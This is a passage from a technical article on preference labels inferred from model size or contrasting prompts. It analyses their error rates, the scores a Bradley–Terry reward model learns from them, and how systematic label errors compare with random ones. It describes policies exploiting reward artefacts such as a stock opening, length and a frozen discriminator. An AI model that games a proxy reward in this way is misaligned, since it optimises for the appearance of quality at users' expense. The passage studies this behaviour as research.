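Two of these values are impossible. If the errors are independent, a checker that is right 67% of the time can agree with the labels at most 67% of the time, even if the labels are perfect. Agreement of 68% or 74% therefore means that the checker was right more than 67% of the time on these pairs, or that it tended to be wrong on the same pairs as the labels.

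The labels and the checker probably make some of the same errors, since a pair that is hard for one method is often hard for another. Suppose half the pairs are easy, so that the label and the checker are each right 95% of the time, and half are hard, so that each is right 55% of the time. Both are then 75% accurate overall, and they agree on 70.5% of pairs. The formula would put the labels' accuracy at 91%. So if the checker is 75% accurate, the corrected 86% for RLCD is better read as an upper estimate.

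### Why GPT-4o agreed with size so often

The correction doesn't work for delta learning. Geng and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of their size labels and, for context, cite an earlier estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. With these two figures, the formula gives a true accuracy of 152%, which is impossible.

Without assuming independence, we can only bound the labels' accuracy. When the label and the checker agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of pairs on which they disagree, which is 19.5% here. If GPT-4o was right about 65% of these pairs, the size labels were right about between 45.5% and 84.5% of them. That range includes 50%, so high agreement with a mediocre judge would not show that the labels are better than chance.

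GPT-4o may, however, have been much more accurate than 65% on these pairs. The 65% comes from a different model judging different responses, and agreement with individual annotators understates a judge's accuracy when the annotators disagree among themselves. Some of the pairs are also easy to judge. Geng and colleagues suspect that their smallest models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves until they reached the length limit, which would explain why the rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 777 tokens (words or parts of words) and the preferred ones from the 3B model only 709. Almost any judge can recognise this kind of failure. If GPT-4o was right about 90% of the pairs, the formula gives a believable label accuracy of 88%.

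The other possibility is that GPT-4o and the size rule share a bias. AI judges tend to favour long responses, so a larger model could be rated higher for writing more. The evidence mostly contradicts this explanation. The larger model's responses were shorter on average, and a model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts wrote responses about 200 characters longer than one trained on the size labels. GPT-4o's bias towards long responses therefore probably caused some of its disagreements with the size rule. Still, a few extremely long responses can distort an average, and when Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs, they found cases where the larger model gave more detail or showed its working while the smaller one gave just the answer. They did not test for other shared biases, such as one towards a confident tone.

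Easier pairs seem to explain most of the agreement better than bias does, but only careful human labels for a sample of these pairs could show how much is due to bias. That share may also differ in other datasets. In *Olmo 3*, many preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. A judge that favours length would agree with many of those labels whether or not they were right.

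### Checking size labels against known answers

Sun and colleagues avoided relying on a biased judge by using questions with known answers. They generated responses to 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and to 8,000 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. For MuSiQue, the models worked as search agents, looking up Wikipedia passages before answering. They then trained Qwen3-8B separately on each set of pairs and measured its average score on four reasoning benchmarks or seven search benchmarks.

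| Larger over smaller model | Task | Checkable pairs | Label right | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B over 3B | Search | 21.3% | 88.2% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | Search | 19.2% | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| AceSearcher, 7B over 3B | Search | 20.8% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | Search | 17.6% | 89.1% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B over 1.5B | Mathematics | 23.6% | 66.3% | 4.7 |
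| Qwen3, 4B over 1.7B | Mathematics | 20.3% | 66.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | Mathematics | 18.8% | 66.7% | 0.8 |

If the larger model's share of correct answers is g points higher and s is the percentage of checkable pairs, the label is right for a fraction ½ + g/(2s) of those pairs. The value of s is similar for both tasks, but the larger models led by 14 to 16 points in search and only 6 to 8 points in mathematics. The accuracy of size labels therefore depends on the task as well as on the models. The same two Qwen3 models produced labels that were 89.0% accurate in search and 66.8% accurate in mathematics.

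Sun and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to all their pairs. Across the whole dataset, the labels were demonstrably wrong in 2% to 3% of search pairs and 6% to 8% of mathematics pairs. Most of the other pairs were tied on the final answer. Checking final answers cannot show whether one wrong solution is better reasoned than another.

Sun and colleagues say that most of the mathematics pairs could not be checked because both responses were wrong. But they also report that the two DeepSeek-R1 models score 83.6% and 70.2% on GSM8K, and at those rates both would be right in more than half of all pairs. The check required an exact match with the known answer, so it may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Some of the apparent label errors in mathematics could therefore come from differences in formatting.

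For search, the researchers discarded pairs in which the larger model's response broke the required format, but kept pairs in which only the smaller model's did. This filter could make the labels look more accurate than model size alone would. But it removed only 3 of the 8,000 Search-R1 pairs, and the Search-R1 labels were 88.2% accurate, so it cannot be the main reason for the labels' high accuracy.

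More accurate labels did not lead to larger gains. The Llama search pairs had the most accurate labels but helped Qwen3-8B least. In mathematics, all three sets of labels were about equally accurate, yet the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.7 points. Seven sets of pairs are too few to establish a rule, but what the model could learn from the preferred responses probably mattered more here than a few points of label accuracy.

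Labels based on model size sometimes made the trained model worse. ZeroSearch trains search agents using a language model that simulates the search engine and makes the results progressively harder to use. When Sun and colleagues preferred a 7B ZeroSearch agent's responses over a 3B agent's, Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue fell by 1.3 points from 28.9. They saw a similar failure with agents trained by another method, SSRL. They suspect that the two ZeroSearch agents had trained against simulated search engines of different difficulty, and so had learned different habits rather than the same skill to different degrees. Their check of label accuracy did not include ZeroSearch, so the labels may have been wrong unusually often, or they may have been mostly right and the model learned the wrong thing from the differences between responses.

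### The error rate depends on the quality

Even for a single pair of models, the error rate depends on which quality is being judged. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate mathematical reasoning from one to five on several qualities. They took every rejected response from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and varied the model that wrote the preferred ones. When the 7B version of s1 wrote them, the preferred responses scored 0.96 points higher on whether each step followed from the last and 0.53 points higher on avoiding redundant steps and digressions. With the strongest model, Nemotron-49B, the gaps were 2.08 and 1.34 points.

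An average lead gives an error rate only if the spread is also known. If the differences between individual responses follow a normal distribution, an average lead of 0.96 points means that 83% of labels are right when the standard deviation is one point, but only 68% when it is two. The wider leads suggest that labels become more accurate as the larger model gets stronger, and that the same labels are less reliable about concision than about logic.

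Lee and colleagues also deliberately reversed the labels, training Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions with incorrect final answers over correct ones. Its average mathematics score still rose slightly above the original 71.1%, compared with 73.0% when it was trained to prefer the correct solutions. They infer that much of what the model learns concerns the quality of the reasoning, not the answer. However, the differences are small, and some of the gain might come from preference training itself, regardless of which response is preferred.

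For some qualities the larger model is worse on average, so the size rule will probably be wrong more often than right. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 14.1 on DROP, a benchmark for reasoning about written passages, while the 0.5B model scores 25.3. A more serious example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on jailbreak resistance and the 1.5B model scores 71.1, although the 3B model refuses unsafe requests more reliably (87.4 against 82.1). Tülu-3-8B-SFT's jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained on responses from these two models.

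Geng and colleagues suspect that the labels favored the wrong responses on jailbreaks, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training on that pair also lowered Tülu's resistance, to 82.0, and training on the original judged data lowered it to 79.1. All three datasets drew on the same requests, which may have offered few useful examples of resisting a jailbreak.

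## What does a reward model learn from these labels?

An inferred label records which prompt or model produced each response, so a reward model that predicts the labels well must be good at recognising the source. Bayes' rule gives the exact scores that this training would ideally produce. These scores reflect quality only to the extent that quality helps identify the source, and a stock phrase may identify the source better than quality does.

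### From guessing the source to a score

Suppose the developer draws one response from p+ and one from p− for the same request, shuffles them and calls them A and B. Write p+(A) for the probability that the language model writes A under the positive prompt, and p−(A) for the probability that it does so under the negative one. There are two ways to get this pair. Either p+ produced A and p− produced B, with probability p+(A) · p−(B), or p− produced A and p+ produced B, with probability p−(A) · p+(B). The shuffling makes both orders equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule gives

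P(A came from p+) = p+(A) · p−(B) / [p+(A) · p−(B) + p−(A) · p+(B)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p+(A) · p−(B) turns this into a logistic function of the difference between two numbers, one for each response:

P(A came from p+) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), with s(y) = log(p+(y) / p−(y)).

The log density ratio s(y) is 0 if both prompts are equally likely to produce the response, 1.1 if p+ is three times as likely as p− to produce it, and −1.1 if p− is three times as likely as p+.

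This is the Bradley–Terry formula with s in place of the reward. For judged labels the formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it may be false. For inferred labels from a single pair of prompts it is true whatever the responses contain. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the ideal reward is

r(x,y) = s(x,y) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any amount that depends only on the request.

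Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove the same result for a scorer that learns to rank a teacher model's answers above a student's. They find the score gap that minimises the expected loss for each pair of possible answers, then show that scoring answers by their log density ratio produces all of these gaps at once. The proof assumes that the set of possible answers is finite, that both models could produce every answer, and that the scorer can give any answer any score. Applying the theorem to contrasting prompts only requires replacing the teacher with p+ and the student with p−, but this application is an inference from the theorem. Yang and colleagues analyse how often RLCD's labels are right, but not which scores they lead to.

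The labels always record correctly which prompt produced each response, but they can be wrong about which response is better. The rate of these errors is a poor guide to what the reward model learns. Under the simple error model from RLCD, if the prompts change only quality, shifting its average by d, the log density ratio rises by d for every unit of quality. With d at 0.66, about a third of the labels favour the worse response, yet the ideal reward model would rank every pair correctly, because its score is 0.66 times quality, plus a constant. The ranking can go wrong when the prompts also change something other than quality.

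The score depends only on what differs between the two prompts. If the answers about the wine stain are equally accurate under both notes and differ only in friendliness, accuracy adds nothing to the score, however much the user cares about it. The score can also depend on differences that don't affect quality. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), which measures how well a classifier can tell a teacher's answers from a student's, notes that a student's text may be recognisable even if its behaviour is the same in the ways that matter. A reward model could score two such answers far apart although neither is better.

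The rejected responses affect the scores as much as the preferred ones do. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse, so A outscores B by 2.77 points. If half of the rejected answers come instead from earlier versions of the student that gave A half the time, the gap shrinks to 2.01, even though the teacher and the two answers are the same.

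A developer who can read the model's probabilities can compute s without a reward model by adding up the log ratios for each token. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a "self-rewarding score" of the same form.

### Where the result is only approximate

The derivation assumes one pair of prompts. RLCD used one pair for helpfulness, but three for story outlines and 16 for harmlessness. Each pair of responses comes from a single prompt pair, which the reward model is not shown. The probability that A came from the positive prompt is then an average over the possible prompt pairs, which usually cannot be written as a function of the difference between two scores. With three prompt pairs, the labels could in principle favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no set of scores can fit.

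Two results about human preferences suggest what happens instead. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when something hidden from the reward model affects the labels, standard training combines the cases by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives. When labels are inferred from how responses were generated, the hidden factor is the prompt pair, so each pair acts like a group of voters. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which responses the developer sampled.

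Mixing may do little harm if all the prompt pairs change the same features by similar amounts. It could even help, because a quirk of one prompt pair would then predict fewer of the labels. Curci and colleagues got better results with answers from nine models, which fits this explanation.

The scores are also unreliable for text that neither prompt is likely to produce. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance under p+ and a one-in-a-billion chance under p−, its log density ratio is 6.9, but it will almost certainly never appear in the training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared two language models by their log ratios and found that the largest differences often belonged to "junk" tokens that neither model would use. To correct for this, the paper multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. A reward model trained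 on sampled text has no such correction. Its scores for very unusual responses are extrapolations, and strong training may push a policy toward those responses.

### How a stock opening can outweigh quality

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 60% of the responses from p+ are good, compared with 40% of those from p−. Suppose also that 80% of the responses from p+ begin with "Great question!", compared with 20% of those from p−, and that the opening is unrelated to quality under either prompt.

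| Response | Share of p+ responses | Share of p− responses | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with the opening | 48% | 8% | 1.79 |
| Bad, with the opening | 32% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Good, without the opening | 12% | 32% | −0.98 |
| Bad, without the opening | 8% | 48% | −1.79 |

In 52% of pairs, one response is good and the other is bad. The label favours the good one in 69% of these, close to the 68% measured for RLCD's helpfulness labels at 7B. But the reward model adds only 0.81 points for being good, compared with 2.77 for the opening. It therefore scores a bad response with the opening 1.96 points higher than a good one without it, and assigns an 88% probability to the bad response being better.

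The 88% is exactly right as a guess about the source, since when p+ produces one of these two kinds of response and p− produces the other, the bad one with the opening comes from p+ 88% of the time. Collecting more pairs would not help, because the reward model would reach these scores with unlimited data.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. On new pairs from the same two prompts, this reward model scores the good response higher in 78% of the pairs that differ in quality, so it seems more accurate than the labels it was trained on. On responses from a neutral prompt, half of them with the opening, it still gets 75% right. It makes mistakes only when the bad response has the opening and the good one does not, and it always does then. A developer would have to test such pairs separately to discover this.

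### What a policy learns from the scores

Putting the ideal reward into the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, the one behind DPO, gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · (p+(y|x) / p−(y|x))^(1/β),

where π_0 is the starting policy. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, derive this formula for the case where the rejected answers come from the starting policy itself and the preferred ones come from a dataset of good answers. If β is 1 in their case, the starting policy cancels out and the new policy exactly matches the source of the preferred answers. A smaller β pushes it further.

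If the starting policy in the example writes good responses half the time and independently uses the opening half the time, training multiplies the odds of a good response by 2.25^(1/β) and the odds of the opening by 16^(1/β).

| | Good responses | Responses with the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| β = 2 | 60% | 80% |
| β = 1 | 69% | 94% |
| β = 0.5 | 84% | 99.6% |

At β = 2, the policy behaves just like the model under p+. With a weaker penalty, it writes good responses more often than the model did under the "helpful" prompt, and it uses the opening almost every time. Training can help even though the reward is distorted, because the reward model prefers a good response to a bad one whenever both have the opening or both lack it. A response can have both features, so the policy can gain on both.

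The opening still limits the improvement in quality, because it uses up most of the drift that the penalty allows. At β = 1, it accounts for 86% of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. If the reward had depended on quality alone, the same total divergence could have raised the share of good responses to 97% instead of 69%.

Training makes the policy worse when the two features conflict. Suppose users ask for a one-word answer, so any opening breaks the instruction, and the reward model applies the same scores as before. A response can be good or have the opening, but not both. If the policy starts with half of each kind, training reduces the share of good responses to 12% at β = 1 and to 2% at β = 0.5.

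RLCD's policies showed something like this amplification. Yang and colleagues measured the percentage of two-word sequences that were distinct in a 10,000-word sample, using at most the first 20 words of each response. For harmlessness with 7B data, the figure was 72.6% for the training pairs but only 42.5% for the trained policy's responses. The starting model scored 74.0%, and a model trained to imitate the p+ responses scored 67.4%, so the repetition came mostly from optimising the reward, not from repetitive data. Yang and colleagues attribute it to similarly worded refusals, which were often appropriate. The repetition was not inevitable, since the policy trained on 30B data scored 68.8%.

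Length is harder to interpret. RLCD's helpfulness policy wrote an average of 118 tokens with 7B data, compared with 79 for the starting model and 35 for the policy trained with AI judging. Yang and colleagues think RLCD was better at learning that longer answers can be more helpful. This is plausible, but the policy would also have learned to write more if p+ had produced longer responses for reasons unrelated to helpfulness. The way the reward is calculated could also favor length. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the reward implicit in two models' probabilities as a sum over tokens, and the log density ratio can be written the same way. If each further sentence in the style of p+ adds a little to the sum, a longer response will score higher even if the extra sentences contain nothing new.

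### The same result in statistics and imitation learning

A classifier that learns to tell two sources apart also estimates how much more likely each example is under one source than the other. Since long before chatbots, statisticians have used classifiers this way when they cannot calculate the probabilities directly. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) connects the contrast between two language models' likelihoods to the likelihood-ratio test and to noise-contrastive estimation, in which a logistic regression separates real data from artificial noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise analyses reward-model training as classification on pairs.

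Generative adversarial networks use such a classifier, called a discriminator, to train a generator whose output should pass for real data. Generative adversarial imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. The discriminator compares an agent's actions with an expert's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. In both methods, the discriminator keeps learning as the other model changes. Once the agent matches the expert, the log density ratio is zero everywhere, so no action earns more reward than another. RLCD trains its reward model once and then fixes it, so a policy that already matches p+ still earns more reward by exaggerating whatever set p+ apart.

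Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above those of a smaller student model, and trained the student on its scores. When they trained the discriminator first and froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning from the student's latest answers, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The frozen version is close to RLCD's design, which may partly explain why RLCD's policies got worse when PPO ran for too long.

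A constantly changing discriminator can forget faults that the student has stopped showing for a while. Ma and colleagues filled half of each training batch with comparisons from recent versions of the student. This changed only the rejected answers in the discriminator's training data, and it improved the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and the judge.

The source can also be too easy to recognise. If no response could plausibly have come from both sources, the log density ratio has no upper limit, and the reward model can reduce its loss almost to zero using any feature that separates the sources. Training then does little to make it learn about quality. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in six models trained with DPO on 10,000 safety-related requests. When GPT-4o's answer always counted as better than the model's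 own, the loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones with almost no overlap.

After this training, 56% of the jailbreak prompts in the test worked on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16% when the model had written both answers itself and a reward model had chosen between them. The safer version differed in both the source of its answers and how they were labeled, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. When Wang and colleagues instead built both kinds of pairs from 10,000 general requests, the two resulting models had the same average on general benchmarks. They also looked for the feature responsible in a related dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the model's own. Matching the answers' lengths lowered the jailbreak success rate only from 51% to 49%, and cleaning up formatting or matching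 relevance raised it slightly. The difference between the sources may be spread over many small features, which would make it hard to remove by filtering.

### POLAR

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately train a reward model to recognize the source of a response. They start from the relation behind DPO, which ties any reward to the log density ratio between the best policy and the starting one. A reward model therefore already distinguishes between two policies. Their method, POLAR, trains it to do this on a large scale before using any human preferences.

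Each training example contains three responses to the same request, two from one language model and one from another. The reward model, POLAR, is given one of the pair as a reference and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the other above the third response. The language models come from a large and varied pool, and none is treated as better than the rest. POLAR therefore learns to judge whether two responses seem to come from the same language model.

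After the responses are generated, people rank three from the same model. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The reward model also needs a good reference answer for every request when it is later used to train a policy. RLCD uses neither human rankings nor reference answers, and relies entirely on the assumption that p+ responses are better.

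Dou and colleagues tested how much the source-recognition stage contributed by leaving it out. They used 7B reward models to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which started with an average of 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. Its average rose to 63.2 with the full method and to 60.8 with only the human rankings and reference answers, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on learning to tell policies apart. The reward model without that stage did well on tests of human preference, even though it trained a weaker policy.

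## Why can systematic errors do more damage than random ones?

In the stock-opening example, 31% of the labels on pairs that differ in quality are wrong. If a bug had reversed 31% of correct labels at random, a reward model with enough data would still rank every good response above every bad one. In the example, even the ideal reward model ranks 22.5% of those pairs the wrong way round, entirely because of where the errors fall.

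### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose accurate labels would favour response A over response B with probability p, and a bug then reverses each label with probability e. The recorded labels favour A with probability

q = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e) · (p − ½).

The bug multiplies every probability's distance from a half by 1 − 2e. If e is below 50%, this factor is positive, so whenever p is above a half, q is too, and A stays ahead by a smaller margin. At an error rate of 31%, the factor is 0.38. A response that should lead by two points then wins 64% of the recorded labels instead of 88%, which gives it a lead of only 0.6 points.

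The smaller leads no longer add up, though. If A deserves a lead of two points over B, and B deserves the same over C, then A should lead C by four. After the errors, the labels imply leads of 0.6 between neighbours, which should add up to 1.2 between A and C, but the labels imply only 0.77. No set of scores fits all three leads, so training settles on a compromise, which keeps the right order if the developer compares all the responses equally often. The scores then rank the responses by average win rate, as in a Borda count, and the errors pull all the win rates towards a half by the same factor. If some responses appear in far more comparisons than others, this argument no longer guarantees the right order.

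Random errors also increase the number of labels a developer needs to rank two close responses with the same confidence. That number grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so at a 31% error rate the developer needs about seven times as many labels as with no errors.

### When the error rate depends on the responses

If the error rate varies from one kind of pair to another, the same formula applies to each kind separately. The labels favour the better response wherever the error rate is below 50% and the worse response wherever it is above 50%. To preserve the whole order, the error rate must be below 50% for every kind of pair, not just on average.

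In the stock-opening example, the error rate depends on which response begins with "Great question!":

| Which response has the opening | Share of pairs that differ in quality | Labels that are wrong | Order under the ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good one | 45.5% | 3% | Right |
| Both or neither | 32.0% | 31% | Right |
| Only the bad one | 22.5% | 88% | Wrong |

The Bradley–Terry model fits labels from a single pair of prompts exactly, so the ideal reward follows the majority in each row and orders 77.5% of these pairs correctly. More labels would only reinforce its errors on the rest. If errors were random and occurred at a rate of 31%, the majority of 25 independent labels on a pair would be right about 98% of the time. Where 88% of the labels are wrong, the majority of 25 would almost always be wrong.

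The overall error rate gives no warning of this. In the example, the opening is unrelated to quality under either prompt, so changing how often it appears leaves the overall error rate at 31%. It changes only how the errors are distributed:

| Responses with the opening, p+ and p− | Labels wrong when only the bad response has it | Pairs the ideal reward orders correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 31% | 100% |
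| 55% and 45% | 40% | 100% |
| 65% and 35% | 61% | 78.5% |
| 80% and 20% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 95% and 5% | 99% | 72% |

The turning point comes when the opening appears in 60% of responses under one prompt and 40% under the other, the same rates as good responses. Once the opening is a better indicator of the prompt than quality is, the ideal reward ranks a bad response with the opening above a good one without it. A fairly weak artefact can cause this if the prompts have only a weak effect on quality.

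### Random and targeted errors in human labels

Real reward models have limited data, so random errors could still change their rankings. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels on its 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion). Wu repeated each run five times with the smaller model and three times with the larger one.

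Accuracy on untouched test pairs barely fell at first. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed and 4.5 points when 30% were reversed, which still left it above 61%. When 50% were reversed, the labels carried no information and its accuracy fell to chance.

The score differences shrank much faster. Wu estimates that they halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. According to the formula, an ideal reward model's score differences would halve by the time 25% of the labels were reversed, if not sooner, so the larger model's scores must have been noticeably different from ideal. The larger model may have needed more than one pass through the data to adjust. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels were already wrong, so the total error rates were higher than the reversal rates.

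The order of some pairs also changed. With 10% of the labels reversed, the reward model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, the figure was 20.4%. Some of these changes would probably appear between any two training runs, but random errors clearly do some damage when data are limited.

Reversing labels also strengthened the link between reward and length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% reversed, and 0.29 with 30% reversed. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, but the correlation between the rankings by length and by score was 0.39. Wu concludes that a reward model trained on pure noise orders responses by length. The 0.39 and the 0.16 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the link grew.

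Errors unrelated to length cannot teach a reward model to prefer long responses. A more likely explanation for the increase up to a 30% error rate is that length is easy to learn, so the model can still learn the labels' existing preference for it when noise hides subtler signs of quality. At 50%, the labels contain no preference for length, so that result must have another cause, perhaps a tendency in the pretrained model. Random errors may therefore make a reward model more dependent on artefacts already in the data.

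Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by margin, which is the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model when the smallest-margin pairs were reversed, and 23% when the largest-margin pairs were.

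This confirms that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage, but the direction is surprising. Reversing every label on the clearest pairs ought to do the most damage, since those labels then consistently favour a much worse response. Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs, but a reversed label on a pair with a large margin shifts the scores more than one on a close pair. The result held for both models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it needs replication before developers use it to decide which errors to fix.

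To test how the damage would affect a policy, Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 requests, then scored the chosen responses with the model trained on the original labels. Responses chosen by that same model scored 0.335 points higher than without selection, while the model trained with 50% of labels reversed produced no improvement. The scores from the model with reversed labels still rose as it chose from more responses, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress.

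### Systematic errors in simulated robot control

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared random and systematic errors at the same overall rate. A script used the true reward to label the better run in each pair of simulated robot runs, then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. A reward model learned from these labels, and an agent learned from the reward model. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

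In the random condition, every label had the same chance of being wrong, whereas in the others the errors fell mainly on particular kinds of pairs, such as runs with similar movements, very different forces at the joints, or almost equal scores from the reward model. The main training method was RIME, which is designed to correct wrong labels during training. It treats a label as correct if it roughly matches the reward model's prediction, and it reverses labels that it identifies as wrong.

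Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of systematic error at four rates on three robots. RIME's agent did worse with systematic errors than with random ones in 65 of these 96 comparisons. The result depended heavily on the robot. Systematic errors were worse in 30 of 32 comparisons for HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 for the four-legged Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 for Walker. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the count shows only a tendency.

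Li and colleagues also tested three methods that make no attempt to clean the labels, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. The most striking results came from HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong, where a higher score means that the robot ran better:

| Pairs on which the errors fell | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similar movements | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
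| Nearly equal scores from the reward model | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Similar movements and nearly equal scores | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME had the highest average with random errors, the case its developers designed it for. When the errors fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally, RIME's agent learned practically nothing, while the methods without cleaning still made progress. This is probably because RIME relies on the reward model's predictions to detect wrong labels. If the model scores both responses in a pair almost equally, a wrong label doesn't contradict its prediction strongly enough to be detected. The reward model then learns from that label, and its updated predictions are used to check other labels.

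This was an extreme case. RIME failed to come first among the four methods in 94% of the HalfCheetah comparisons, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than that baseline on HalfCheetah but better on the other two robots. Cleaning the labels can still help, but a method's success against random errors is a poor guide to how well it handles systematic ones.

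Some systematic errors did less harm than random ones. On Walker, with 40% of labels wrong, RIME's agent scored 360 when the errors fell on runs with similar movements and 120 when they were random. Li and colleagues explain that similar runs usually deserve similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly does little harm. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, the agent scored 2,907 when errors were concentrated on pairs with very different hand movements, compared with 1,238 for random errors at the same 40% rate. Li and colleagues suspect that this conspicuous pattern makes the wrong labels easier for RIME to recognise.

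An experiment with an AI judge gave an even larger difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, judged which of two pictures showed a more upright pole on a moving cart. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly because the two poles leaned at nearly the same angle. The agent trained on its labels scored −201, where zero is best, while an agent trained with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. Larger judges made far fewer errors, but their agents did somewhat worse than agents trained with random errors at those lower rates. Li and colleagues ran each larger judge only once, so this reversal may be due to chance.

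Errors on near ties can therefore be harmless if the two runs really are almost equally good, since either label is then nearly right. But they can be very damaging if the reward model merely scores the runs equally, because the runs may differ a great deal and the wrong labels can stop the model from learning the difference. This may also partly explain Wu's result, since a small margin can mean that the reward model has missed a real difference.

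### Errors that weaken a preference without reversing it

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that "systematic shift noise" did almost no harm to their reward models. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated how much better one response was than another, from −3 to +3, with 0 for a tie. Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to predict the rating itself and learned the thresholds that separate one rating from the next.

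They changed the ratings in two ways. In the shift condition, they moved a rating one step up or one step down with equal probability, without going beyond the ends of the scale. In the random condition, they replaced it with any of the seven ratings, chosen at random. They then measured average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Ratings changed | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
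| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| All | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating by one step made no clear difference, while replacing every rating left the reward model close to chance. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. But each rating was equally likely to move up or down, so the average rating stayed the same except at the ends of the scale, leaving little bias to absorb.

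More importantly, a one-step shift can never reverse a preference. A rating of +1 becomes either 0 or +2, so the better response is at worst tied. Random replacement can reverse a preference, because three of the seven ratings favour the other response. Replacing 75% of the ratings reverses about 32% of the preferences and turns another 11% into ties. With 32% reversed, close to the 31% error rate in the stock-opening example, the reward model lost 12 percentage points of accuracy but still learned a good deal.

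The experiment shows that small errors in the strength of a preference matter much less than errors in its direction. An inferred label records only a winner, so any error reverses the preference. A more direct test of systematic error would shift the ratings to favour one kind of response, such as longer ones. Enough of those shifts could turn ties and mild preferences into a consistent preference for longer responses.

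### Signs of artefacts in training on inferred labels

These three studies added errors to labels that people or scripts had made by comparing responses. When labels are inferred, the errors come from the labeling method itself, so the evidence is less direct. Researchers can look for changes in the trained policy that seem unrelated to the intended quality.

Length is one candidate in RLCD. Yang and colleagues set a limit of 300 tokens but otherwise left the policies free to write as much or as little as they liked. The average lengths in tokens were:

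| Task and data | Starting model | Imitation of p+ responses | AI judging | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
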